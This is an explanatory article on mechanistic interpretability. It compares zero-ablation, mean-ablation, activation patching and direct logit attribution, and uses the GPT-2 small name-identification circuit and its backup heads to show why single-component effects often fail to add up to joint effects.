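# Zero-ablation and linear attribution: how much of a joint patch effect does each component account for?

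## The question and the measurements

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal components. These can be attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons, or anything else that the researcher can change separately. Much of the work on language models uses interventions, in which a researcher changes the output of some part of the network while it processes a prompt, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the prediction changes. Interpreting the result is harder when several components change together, because the researcher has one number and usually wants to divide it among them.

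A much-used example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an analyst alters three attention heads at once and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops by 2.0 points. Altering the same heads one at a time gives drops of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. A formula that computes each head's contribution from the unaltered run gives 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Neither list sums to 2.0, and the first head accounts for 15% of the drop by the first list and 70% by the second. Both lists are correct, but they measure different things, and explaining what each one measures requires looking at how the model assembles its prediction.

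### The residual stream and the logit difference

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Transformers, the usual architecture for such models, keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token position in the prompt. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs compute their outputs from the vector's current value and add them to it.

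Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They also show that the heads of one layer are separate terms in the sum, although textbooks usually present them as a single joint operation. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, so the final stream at the last position is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs, twelve MLP outputs and some constants. A later component can cancel an earlier term by adding its negative, but nothing multiplies or overwrites the stream.

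The final normalization divides the stream by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the result into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Exponentiating and rescaling the logits gives the probabilities.

Most work on heads and circuits measures the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to probability because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage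 point or by forty, depending on what the other components contribute. The subtraction also removes the influence of components that favour both names equally. They describe the logit difference as a "mostly linear" function of the residual stream, since normalization keeps it from being fully linear.

### Replacing activations

Activation patching replaces the outputs of chosen components with outputs that the same components produced on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs of the model. The first run processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second processes a counterfactual prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which differs only in the respect under study. The third repeats the counterfactual run but overwrites the chosen component's output with its stored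 clean value. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" in the third run than in the second, the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The patch effect is the change in the output measure between these two runs. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs, so that 1 means full restoration and 0 means none.

Denoising patches clean activations into a counterfactual run, while noising patches counterfactual activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two can give different results for the same component. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Noising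 either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of everything upstream. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing from the prompt. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the clean answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

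Patching in either direction measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that the text is English behaves the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model would perform much worse without it.

Zero-ablation needs no second prompt. It replaces a component's output with zeros, which removes everything the component contributes, including what it contributes to every prompt alike. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, lists it as the option for when no contrasting pair of prompts is available. Wang and colleagues tried it and found the results noisy. They tentatively suggest that this is because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may have come to depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset, which zeroing also removes.

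They used mean-ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. They computed the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head that outputs a name then still outputs something name-like, but without the information about which name occurs twice.

The choice between zero- and mean-ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small groups of units both ways and compared the drops in accuracy on grammatical tests. The two sets of drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

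The result of a mean-ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, labels a sentence after a few labelled examples in the prompt. To test whether 67 heads they had identified were enough, they kept those heads and the late MLPs and replaced every other head's output at the final position with its average. When the averages were taken over ordinary text, the logit difference fell from +1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so the test did not distinguish the identified heads from random ones. It did distinguish them when the averages came from prompts of the same form with the same pair of labels, so a report of a mean-ablation is incomplete unless it states which prompts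 were used.

### Single and joint effects

Some notation will keep the measurements apart. Let S be a set of components and Y(S) the output measure, here always the logit difference unless the text names another, after the analyst has changed the components in S. Y(∅) is the value with nothing changed. The effect of changing S is

E(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S),

which is positive when the change hurts the right answer. If S has one member, E(S) is that component's single effect. If S has several members and the analyst changes them all in the same run, E(S) is their joint effect. The value depends on the replacement, so an E(S) from zeros and an E(S) from counterfactual activations are different quantities, and one should say which is meant. With zeros, the single effect is the component's zero-ablation sensitivity.

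The definition is standard, though details vary. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity with the opposite sign, both for a single component and for a set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses do(S ← 0) for the zero-ablation of a whole set, where the empty set leaves the model intact. For denoising, Y(∅) is the score on the counterfactual prompt. A patch that restores the right answer then makes E(S) negative, so people who denoise generally flip the sign.

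In all of these cases, every component after the change recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. Sometimes the new outputs offset the change, which is known as self-repair. E({i}) therefore includes both the effect of component i and the responses of later components to it.

The definition also doesn't constrain how E({1, 2}) relates to E({1}) and E({2}). Separate experiments measure the three effects, and the interaction term, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects, can be positive or negative. Ten heads have 1,023 non-empty subsets, each with its own effect, but an analyst who reports one score per head reports only ten numbers. Those numbers can represent all 1,023 effects only if the effects are additive.

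### Direct logit attribution

A linear attribution avoids the problem by definition, because it assigns each component i a score aᵢ and scores a set by adding up its members' scores. Gradients, regressions and Shapley values all yield such scores, but for logit differences, interpretability researchers most readily use direct logit attribution, which gets the scores straight from the residual stream.

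Take the stream at the last position just before the final normalization. It equals e + Σ cᵢ, where e is the embedding and cᵢ is the output of the i-th head or MLP layer. Let ρ be the number by which the normalization divides, in many recent models the root mean square of the stream's entries. Let w be the answer direction, that is, the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, with each entry multiplied by the normalization's learned gain. Gao and Gao state the result as an identity:

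Y(∅) = (w · e + Σ w · cᵢ) / ρ

The direct logit attribution of component i is its own term,

aᵢ = w · cᵢ / ρ.

The scores, including the embedding's, sum to the logit difference because a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products and every term has the same divisor. GPT-2 uses an older form of normalization that also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues point out that the subtraction is a fixed linear operation that can be folded into w, so only the division varies from prompt to prompt. The constant becomes one more term in the sum.

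Gao and Gao checked the identity on every prompt they used. The terms reproduced the logit difference of Qwen3-4B with a mean error of 0.045 nats, the natural-logarithm units of logits. On prompts with twelve examples, the average difference was +0.68, of which the attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, the heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. The sum is very accurate, but even an exact sum would not show that removing a component changes the logit difference by that component's score, and the formula leaves out two effects of actually removing one.

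The smaller of them is the normalization. Since ρ depends on the whole stream, it changes when any component's output changes. Suppose three components have w · cᵢ equal to 6, 3 and −1, with ρ = 2 and no contribution from the embedding. The logit difference is 4 and the scores are 3, 1.5 and −0.5. If we subtract the first output from the final stream and freeze the other components and ρ, the logit difference falls to 1, a drop of exactly the first component's score of 3. If ρ instead shrinks to 1.6, the logit difference falls to 1.25, a drop of 2.75.

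*READ* (2026), a paper on attributing the decisions of a video classifier, makes the same point geometrically. After normalization, a logit depends on the stream's direction and not its length, so an output that only lengthens the stream has no effect, yet the fixed-divisor formula gives it credit. The logit is insensitive to the part of the readout direction that lies along the stream, and this part amounted to 32–44% of the whole over the range of logits the paper covers. That figure is for single logits in one vision model and may not carry over to logit differences in a language model. Some work on language models drops the divisor, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does in its definition. For one prompt, this rescales all scores by the same factor and preserves their proportions, but it can change the proportions in averages over prompts because ρ differs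 between prompts.

The larger omission is a component's effect on the output through later components. Direct logit attribution counts only what a head itself adds along w at the last position. If a head in layer 3 supplies information that a head in layer 9 turns into the answer, the method attributes the effect to the layer-9 head and may attribute none of it to the layer-3 head. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a head's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through other heads.

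Gao and Gao measured both for a group of heads they call readers because they collect the labels from the examples in the prompt. When a counterfactual prompt reverses the right answer, the readers' direct contribution accounts for 0.36 of a 1.33-nat swing, or 27%, and heads in the last six layers account for most of the remainder. When they instead patched the outputs of twenty readers from the counterfactual prompt and let the later layers recompute, the answer moved by 1.08 nats out of 1.80, or 60%. The two experiments used different sets of prompts, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the readers have a large total effect on the answer despite a small direct contribution, so any statement of their share needs to make clear which of the two is meant.

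The first four measurements in the table apply to a single component or to a set. Numbers that the table lists as not adding up by construction may still add up in a given model on given prompts, but this has to be tested by experiment.

| Measurement | What the analyst replaces | What recomputes downstream | Question the number answers | Additive by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Activations in the clean run, with those from the counterfactual prompt | Everything after the change | How far does the clean answer need what these components carry about the difference between the prompts? | No |
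| Denoising | Activations in the counterfactual run, with those from the clean prompt | Everything after the change | How far are these components enough to bring the clean answer back? | No |
| Zero-ablation | The components' outputs, with zeros | Everything after the change | How far does the answer fall without any output from these components? | No |
| Mean-ablation | The components' outputs, with their averages over a stated set of prompts | Everything after the change | How far does the answer need what varies in these outputs across those prompts? | No |
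| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Nothing; ρ and all other outputs keep their values from the clean run | How much do these components themselves add along the answer direction? | Yes |

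## The heads that choose a name in GPT-2 small

The Mary-and-John sentences are the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour inside a language model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit that completes them as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic model. The effects of single components in this circuit do not add up to their joint effect. When an experimenter removes the heads that write "Mary", other heads write it instead, so the effect of removing either group depends on whether the other is still there.

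### The circuit

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object and John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject. Researchers call the task of predicting the next word, "Mary", indirect object identification. One way to solve it is to list the names, remove any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes.

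Nine of the heads, called the upstream heads below, detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Previous-token and induction heads produce the same result in two steps. A previous-token head copies information about the first "John" to the word after it, and an induction head at the second "John" attends to that word. Four S-inhibition heads carry the upstream heads' signal to the last position in the prompt, where it makes the next class of heads attend less to "John".

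The next class consists of three name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero. Two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents large losses when the model picks the wrong name.

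Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching. This technique replaces a head's output with the one it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the head's direct route to the logits. All other heads keep their clean outputs. Patching changed the logit difference much for only a few late heads. Patching the three name movers lowered it, and patching the two negative name movers raised it. To check that the name movers copy names, they passed the representations of names through each head's weights. For the name movers, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

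This search missed the last class, the eight backup name movers, because they contribute little while the name movers are working. They appeared only when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together and measured the direct effects of the remaining heads again. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues gave the backup label to heads outside the other classes whose direct effect then exceeded 2%, a choice they described as arbitrary in their own paper. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, L11H2 attends mostly to the first "John" and writes in favour of "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for predictions about interventions, reproduced the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups of these heads.

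Wang and colleagues found a cruder example of the same problem in the MLP layers. The model could still do the task when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but not when they knocked out all eleven together. The small individual effects of these layers are therefore a poor guide to their joint effect. The heads show in more detail how this can happen.

### Name movers and backups together

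Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroed the name movers and the backups one at a time and in groups. They used four samples of 96 sentences, all from one template, on which the intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57. (The average of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues report comes from fifteen templates.)

| Heads set to zero | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
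|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The discrepancy in the last row comes from the interaction between the two groups. If we treat each group as one component, the interaction term is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. Within each group, the joint effect is slightly below the sum of the single effects. Zeroing many heads is not enough to explain the discrepancy, since a random set of heads of the same size was approximately additive.

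Rescaling the scores does not help. Multiplying all eleven single effects by 1.94 would make them sum to 1.30, but the rescaled scores would predict an effect of 0.58 for zeroing the name movers alone, about twice the actual effect of 0.28. The name movers' share of the damage also depends on the order of removal. They account for 0.28 of the 1.30 (22%) if they are zeroed first, and 1.00 (77%) if they are zeroed after the backups.

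Direct logit attribution gives the name movers a combined contribution of +2.52 along the answer direction in the intact model, the backups +0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Zeroing the name movers removes their 2.52, but the backups' contribution rises to +1.68 and that of the other heads to +0.39, so the logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. They add that removing a component usually still has a visible effect, and cite an estimate that backups restore about 70% of its contribution. Here the loss is only 11% of the name movers' original contribution, which would be easy to overlook in a list of 144 heads.

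The eight backup heads account for less than half of the compensation. They contribute 1.11 more than before, and the other 133 heads contribute 1.17 more. Part of the second increase probably comes from the negative name movers, since the total also rises when a head lowers the right answer by less than before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes seven heads in this circuit as counterweights, whose opposition is already present in the intact model.

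Gong and colleagues tested separately whether the backups preserve the answer, because a larger direct contribution does not by itself prove that they do. They zeroed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, which stopped them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Zeroing the backups instead lowered it by 1.02, because that removes their ordinary contribution as well as their response.

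The response is also gradual. When Gong and colleagues shrank the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time, the average effect of zeroing one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them gone. The first quarter of the shrinkage lowered the logit difference by 0.08 and the last quarter lowered it by 0.04. So even for this one group of heads, the drop in logit difference is not proportional to the shrinkage, and extrapolating from a partial removal would overestimate the drop from removing them completely.

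### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already suspected that several heads did the same job and removed them as a group. With 144 heads, there are too many possible groups to test them all. Gong and colleagues' alternative, conditional co-ablation, takes less computation. The analyst supplies a set of heads known to matter, here the three name movers, and every other head is a candidate. The procedure then runs as follows.

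1. Run the intact model on the prompts and store its logits for the whole vocabulary.
2. Zero each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Zero the name movers together and store the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. Zero each candidate along with the name movers and measure how far the logits move from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the candidate's movement in the intact model from its movement with the name movers gone, and rank the candidates by the difference.

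The method measures movement as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A change that adds the same amount to every logit does not affect the probabilities and counts as zero. For 141 candidates, the method needs 283 altered runs over the prompts and no gradients.

The subtraction in the last step removes the importance that a head had all along. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interaction terms that link it to the name movers. For a group of three or four heads, the interaction term is the part of the joint effect left after all effects of smaller subsets are accounted for. The method therefore captures pairs, triples and the full group of four without measuring each of them. It does not show how the sum divides among them, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

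Gong and colleagues use a small example to prove that scores taken one head at a time from the intact model can fail. In the example, the right answer receives q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the name movers are present, b is 1 if the backup is present, and each is 0 otherwise. With the name movers present, the answer receives 1 whatever b is, so zeroing the backup does nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as for a head with no connection to the answer. If the name movers are removed, the answer receives b and depends entirely on the backup. Any score that uses only a head's own activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head.

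On GPT-2 small, the method ranked the eight backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, and guessing would give 0.5. The best attribution method on the intact model, the gradient-based AtP\* GradDrop, reached 0.665, and ranking heads by the size of their single effects gave 0.603. Measuring the heads only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and how far they moved the logits. Removing these triples instead of the name movers gave about 0.40.

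However, the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how well the backups are hidden, because real backups are not perfectly dormant. In the intact model they attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by that attention alone gives 0.96, although this requires knowing the task. Ranking them by how closely their output sizes vary with those of the name movers, also without removing anything, gives 0.93. Gong and colleagues report both results, and neither ranking uses an attribution score. The intact model doesn't show how large the backups' effects will become.

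The test is also somewhat circular, because the list of backups came from an experiment that removed the name movers, and the method removes them too. To address this, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list from the intact model alone, picking heads that attend and copy like name movers but make a small direct contribution. Three of the five heads on this list are among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it and the single effects scored 0.444, so the circularity does not explain the result.

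A high ranking is weaker evidence about any one head. Only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups, but freezing all eight causes a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented group, so some of the others evidently take part in the repair. The method also measures the size of a change across the vocabulary, regardless of whether it helps "Mary". For every documented backup, less than 1% of the measured change lay along the direction that separates the two names. Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time to measure how much of the repair each carried. In the name-mover experiments, the rank correlation between these measurements and the method's scores was only about 0.20. The method is a good way to choose which heads to test next, but measuring how much each contributes still requires an ablation.

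### A part that costs more than the whole

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same circuit by patching heads rather than zeroing them. For 1,000 pairs of prompts, they replaced each head's activations at every position with those it produces on a counterfactual sentence with the same template and three unrelated names. Their figures are therefore noising effects and are not directly comparable with Gong and colleagues' ablations.

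Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Patching only the circuit had the larger effect in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd sentences do not explain the result. Patching only the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit and the other heads as two components, the interaction term is −2.52.

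In the intact model, patching the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model choose the right name. Once the circuit has been patched, patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction term is the difference between these two effects.

Suppose someone now asks what percentage of the heads' effect the circuit accounts for. Dividing 4.75 by 3.68 gives 129%. By the same method the other heads account for 39%, and the two shares sum to 168%. An analyst can force them to sum to 100% by patching the groups one after the other, but the shares then depend on the order:

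| Order of patching | Share of the circuit | Share of the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 129% | −29% |
| Other heads first | 61% | 39% |

The second row is close to how researchers usually test a circuit, which is to keep it, ablate everything else and report how much of the behaviour survives. A loss of 1.44 out of 3.68 leaves 61%, which sounds like an incomplete explanation of the behaviour. Removing the same 26 heads, as in the first row, gives 129%, which cannot be a share of a total. Both calculations are correct, but 3.68 is not a total that can be divided between the circuit and the other heads.

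### Noising and denoising scores

To see how far a single head's score depends on the rest of the network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues both noise and denoise each head, which gives two scores:

noising score = Y(clean) − Y(clean, with the head's counterfactual output)

denoising score = Y(counterfactual, with the head's clean output) − Y(counterfactual)

Both scores compare the head's clean output with its counterfactual one. The rest of the network processes the clean prompt in the noising score and the counterfactual prompt in the denoising score. If the head's output had the same effect in both settings, the scores would be equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising score minus the denoising score INT, for interaction.

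Inserting the clean output of the name mover L9H9 into a run on three unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.575, its denoising score, because nothing else in that run promotes "Mary". Replacing the same output in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, its noising score, because the rest of the network makes up most of the loss. L9H9 ranks first among all 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising. Its noising score is negative, so replacing its output increases the logit difference in favor of "Mary", even though L9H6 is one of the three name movers that write that name. The three name movers' denoising scores sum to 4.48 and their noising scores to 0.20.

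| Head | Class | Noising score | Denoising score | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.473 | 1.085 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.378 | 0.821 | −0.443 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.020 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.000 | +0.544 |
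| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.001 | +0.451 |

The S-inhibition and upstream heads show the reverse pattern. Patching L5H5, an induction head, lowers the metric by 1.08 in the clean run but raises it by only 0.02 in the counterfactual run. Its signal roughly indicates that a name has occurred before, and where. That helps the model choose between Mary and John, but it is useless in a sentence with three different names, none of them Mary or John. The signal needs other clean activations to act on, as "Nobel" needed "Peace" in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit.

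Under Vaidyanathan and colleagues' definitions, the denoising score is the effect through the head alone, while the noising score mixes this effect with INT. This doesn't make denoising the better measure of importance, since neither ranking recovers the circuit. Keeping the 26 heads with the highest denoising scores loses eight of the nine upstream heads, which the name movers need to leave out the right name. Ranking by noising keeps all nine but loses L9H6 and several backups.

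How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. INT is bounded by how far apart the clean and counterfactual activations are and by how sharply the later layers curve between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of all heads on several tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the counterfactual changes one word between singular and plural. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a year-range task, in which the model has to give an end year later than the start year.

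Larger models gave lower values on the two tasks with the more distant counterfactuals. The lowest were 0.15 for the names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the years in GPT-2 XL. On these tasks, a head's rank by one score barely predicts its rank by the other.

Counterfactuals close to the clean prompt make the scores nearly agree, but this is not a reason to prefer them, because they hide part of the circuit. A counterfactual that only swaps Mary and John still contains a repeated name, so much of the upstream heads' output stays the same, and the experiment no longer tests the step on which the scores would differ. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26 by noising, including L5H5, which ranks second when the counterfactual has three unrelated names.

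The scores also vary a good deal between sentences. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is larger than the average score. The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but a head's score on any one sentence may be quite different from its average.

### Interaction terms between chosen heads

INT compares one head with everything else in the network across two prompts, whereas the interaction terms in the rest of this text compare two chosen components, both patched in the same clean run. The two quantities can have opposite signs, as two simple networks show.

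Suppose a model scores 1 point for the right answer and needs both of two heads to produce it, as in an AND gate. Noising either head lowers the score by 1 and denoising either one alone gains nothing, so each has an INT of +1. Noising both lowers the score by 1 and the single effects sum to 2, so the interaction term between them is −1. If either head is enough, as in an OR gate, the signs of the INT and the interaction term flip. Noising one head alone doesn't change the score and denoising it alone raises the score by 1, so its INT is −1. Noising both lowers the score by 1 and the single effects sum to 0, so the interaction term is +1.

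The S-inhibition heads and the upstream heads behave like the AND gate. All of them have positive INT, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction term for all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one upstream head, from −0.004 to −0.503. The largest in magnitude is between L8H6 and L5H5. Their single effects are 1.21 and 1.08, but the effect of patching both is only about 1.79. L5H5's signal reaches the output partly through L8H6, and adding the single effects counts that shared route once for each head on it.

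INT does not show how two heads combine, though. The negative name movers also have positive INT, yet all eight of their interaction terms with the S-inhibition heads are positive. Patching L10H7 on its own raises the logit difference by 1.25, but patching it after L8H6 has been patched raises it by only 0.62, because L10H7 does less harm when the S-inhibition signal is missing. INT is thus positive both for an upstream head that becomes less useful after L8H6 is patched and for a negative name mover that becomes less harmful. To find out how two heads combine, one has to patch them together.

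### Which backups respond

The same distinction matters for the backups. Four of them behave like name movers, and all four have negative INT, as the OR gate would suggest. Their effects should grow once the name movers are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by patching each backup with the name movers intact and again with all three name movers patched. In the table, the effect with the name movers patched is the single effect plus the interaction term.

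| Backup | Behaves like a name mover? | Single effect | Effect with the name movers patched | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | No | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | No | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |

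L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 hardly change, although they resemble name movers more than most of the group, so their negative INT must come from something other than the loss of the three name movers. Of the eight heads, L11H2 changes the most. It works against the right answer in the intact model and for it after the name movers are lost, and it accounts for more than half of the growth in the eight single effects. The negative name mover L10H7, which nobody classes as a backup, changes more than any of the eight, from −1.25 to +0.27. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that heads outside the documented eight provide over half of the compensation.

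Gong and colleagues nevertheless found that the backups respond as a group, and their method ranks the group highly. They report that the average effect of a backup rises from 0.046 to 0.102 when all three name movers are gone. The two results are compatible because an average can rise while three of the eight heads stay the same. The average also rises in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, from 0.06 to 0.19. Both papers find an increase for L10H6, the one backup that Gong and colleagues describe in detail. Its direct contribution triples, from 0.07 to 0.21.

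Still, zeroing and patching could affect a single head differently. Zeroing a name mover removes its output, while patching replaces it with an output of ordinary size that carries an unrelated name. A later head that responds to the lack of any name might therefore respond to zeroing but not to patching. One of Gong and colleagues' checks counts somewhat against this explanation. When they replaced the heads' outputs with ones drawn at random from other prompts and positions, the ROC-AUC rose slightly, to 0.961, so the ranking of the group does not depend on zeros. But those replacements did not come from matched counterfactual sentences, and the ranking is based on changes over the whole vocabulary, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure only the difference between two names. A head can respond strongly by the first measure and not at all by the second. To find out whether L10H10,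 L10H1 and L9H0 are backups, someone would have to measure each head's logit-difference effect on the same sentences, with the name movers first zeroed and then patched.

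## Zeroing a component compared with patching it

Interactions cause many of the disagreements between zeroing and patching in the Mary-and-John circuit, but the two methods can disagree even in a network without interactions. For example, suppose a network's logit difference is just the sum of two components' contributions, which are 5 and 1 on the clean prompt and 4.5 and −1 on the counterfactual prompt.

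| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on the clean prompt | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Contribution on the counterfactual prompt | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Effect of zeroing on the clean prompt | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Share of the zeroing total | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| Patch effect (noising) | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Share of the patching total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

An analyst who used the zeroing scores to explain the 2.5-point difference between the prompts would attribute most of it to component 1, which hardly changes between them. Checking whether the single effects sum to the joint effect would not reveal the mistake, because zeroing and patching effects are both perfectly additive. Direct logit attribution would mislead the analyst in the same way, because its scores on the clean prompt are also 5 and 1.

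In this network, we can recover the patch effects by also zeroing the components on the counterfactual prompt. This gives 4.5 and −1, and subtracting these from 5 and 1 gives patch effects of 0.5 and 2. Mean-ablation can also give the right shares. If the averages are taken over the two prompts, they are 4.75 and 0, so the effects are 0.25 and 1, half the patch effects. If other prompts gave averages of 2 and 1, the effects would be 3 and 0, and mean-ablation would attribute the whole effect to component 1.

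### The general formula

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version for additive networks. Suppose that component i writes a fixed direction into the residual stream with strength αᵢ(x) on prompt x, and that each unit of strength adds βᵢ to the logit difference. If x is the clean prompt and x′ the counterfactual one, then

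noising effect = βᵢ (αᵢ(x) − αᵢ(x′))

zeroing effect = βᵢ αᵢ(x)

The patch effect depends on how much the component's output differs between the prompts, while the zeroing effect depends on how far that output is from zero. The two effects are equal only if the component contributes nothing on the counterfactual prompt, and neither limits the size of the other. Component 1 above has a large zeroing effect and a small patch effect, and component 2 has the reverse.

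Khemais constructs a case in which every component looks decisive when patched but dispensable when zeroed. In its smallest version, two components each contribute +1 on a prompt where the right answer is "Mary" and −0.5 on a prompt where it is "John". The model answers "Mary" if the sum is positive. On the "John" prompt the sum is −1. Patching in either component's output from the "Mary" prompt raises the sum to +0.5, which changes the answer to "Mary". Zeroing either component raises the sum only to −0.5, so the answer stays "John".

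The name movers in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern, but other heads there measurably compensate for the ablation. In Khemais's example, nothing responds to it. A large patch effect with a small ablation effect is therefore not enough to establish self-repair.

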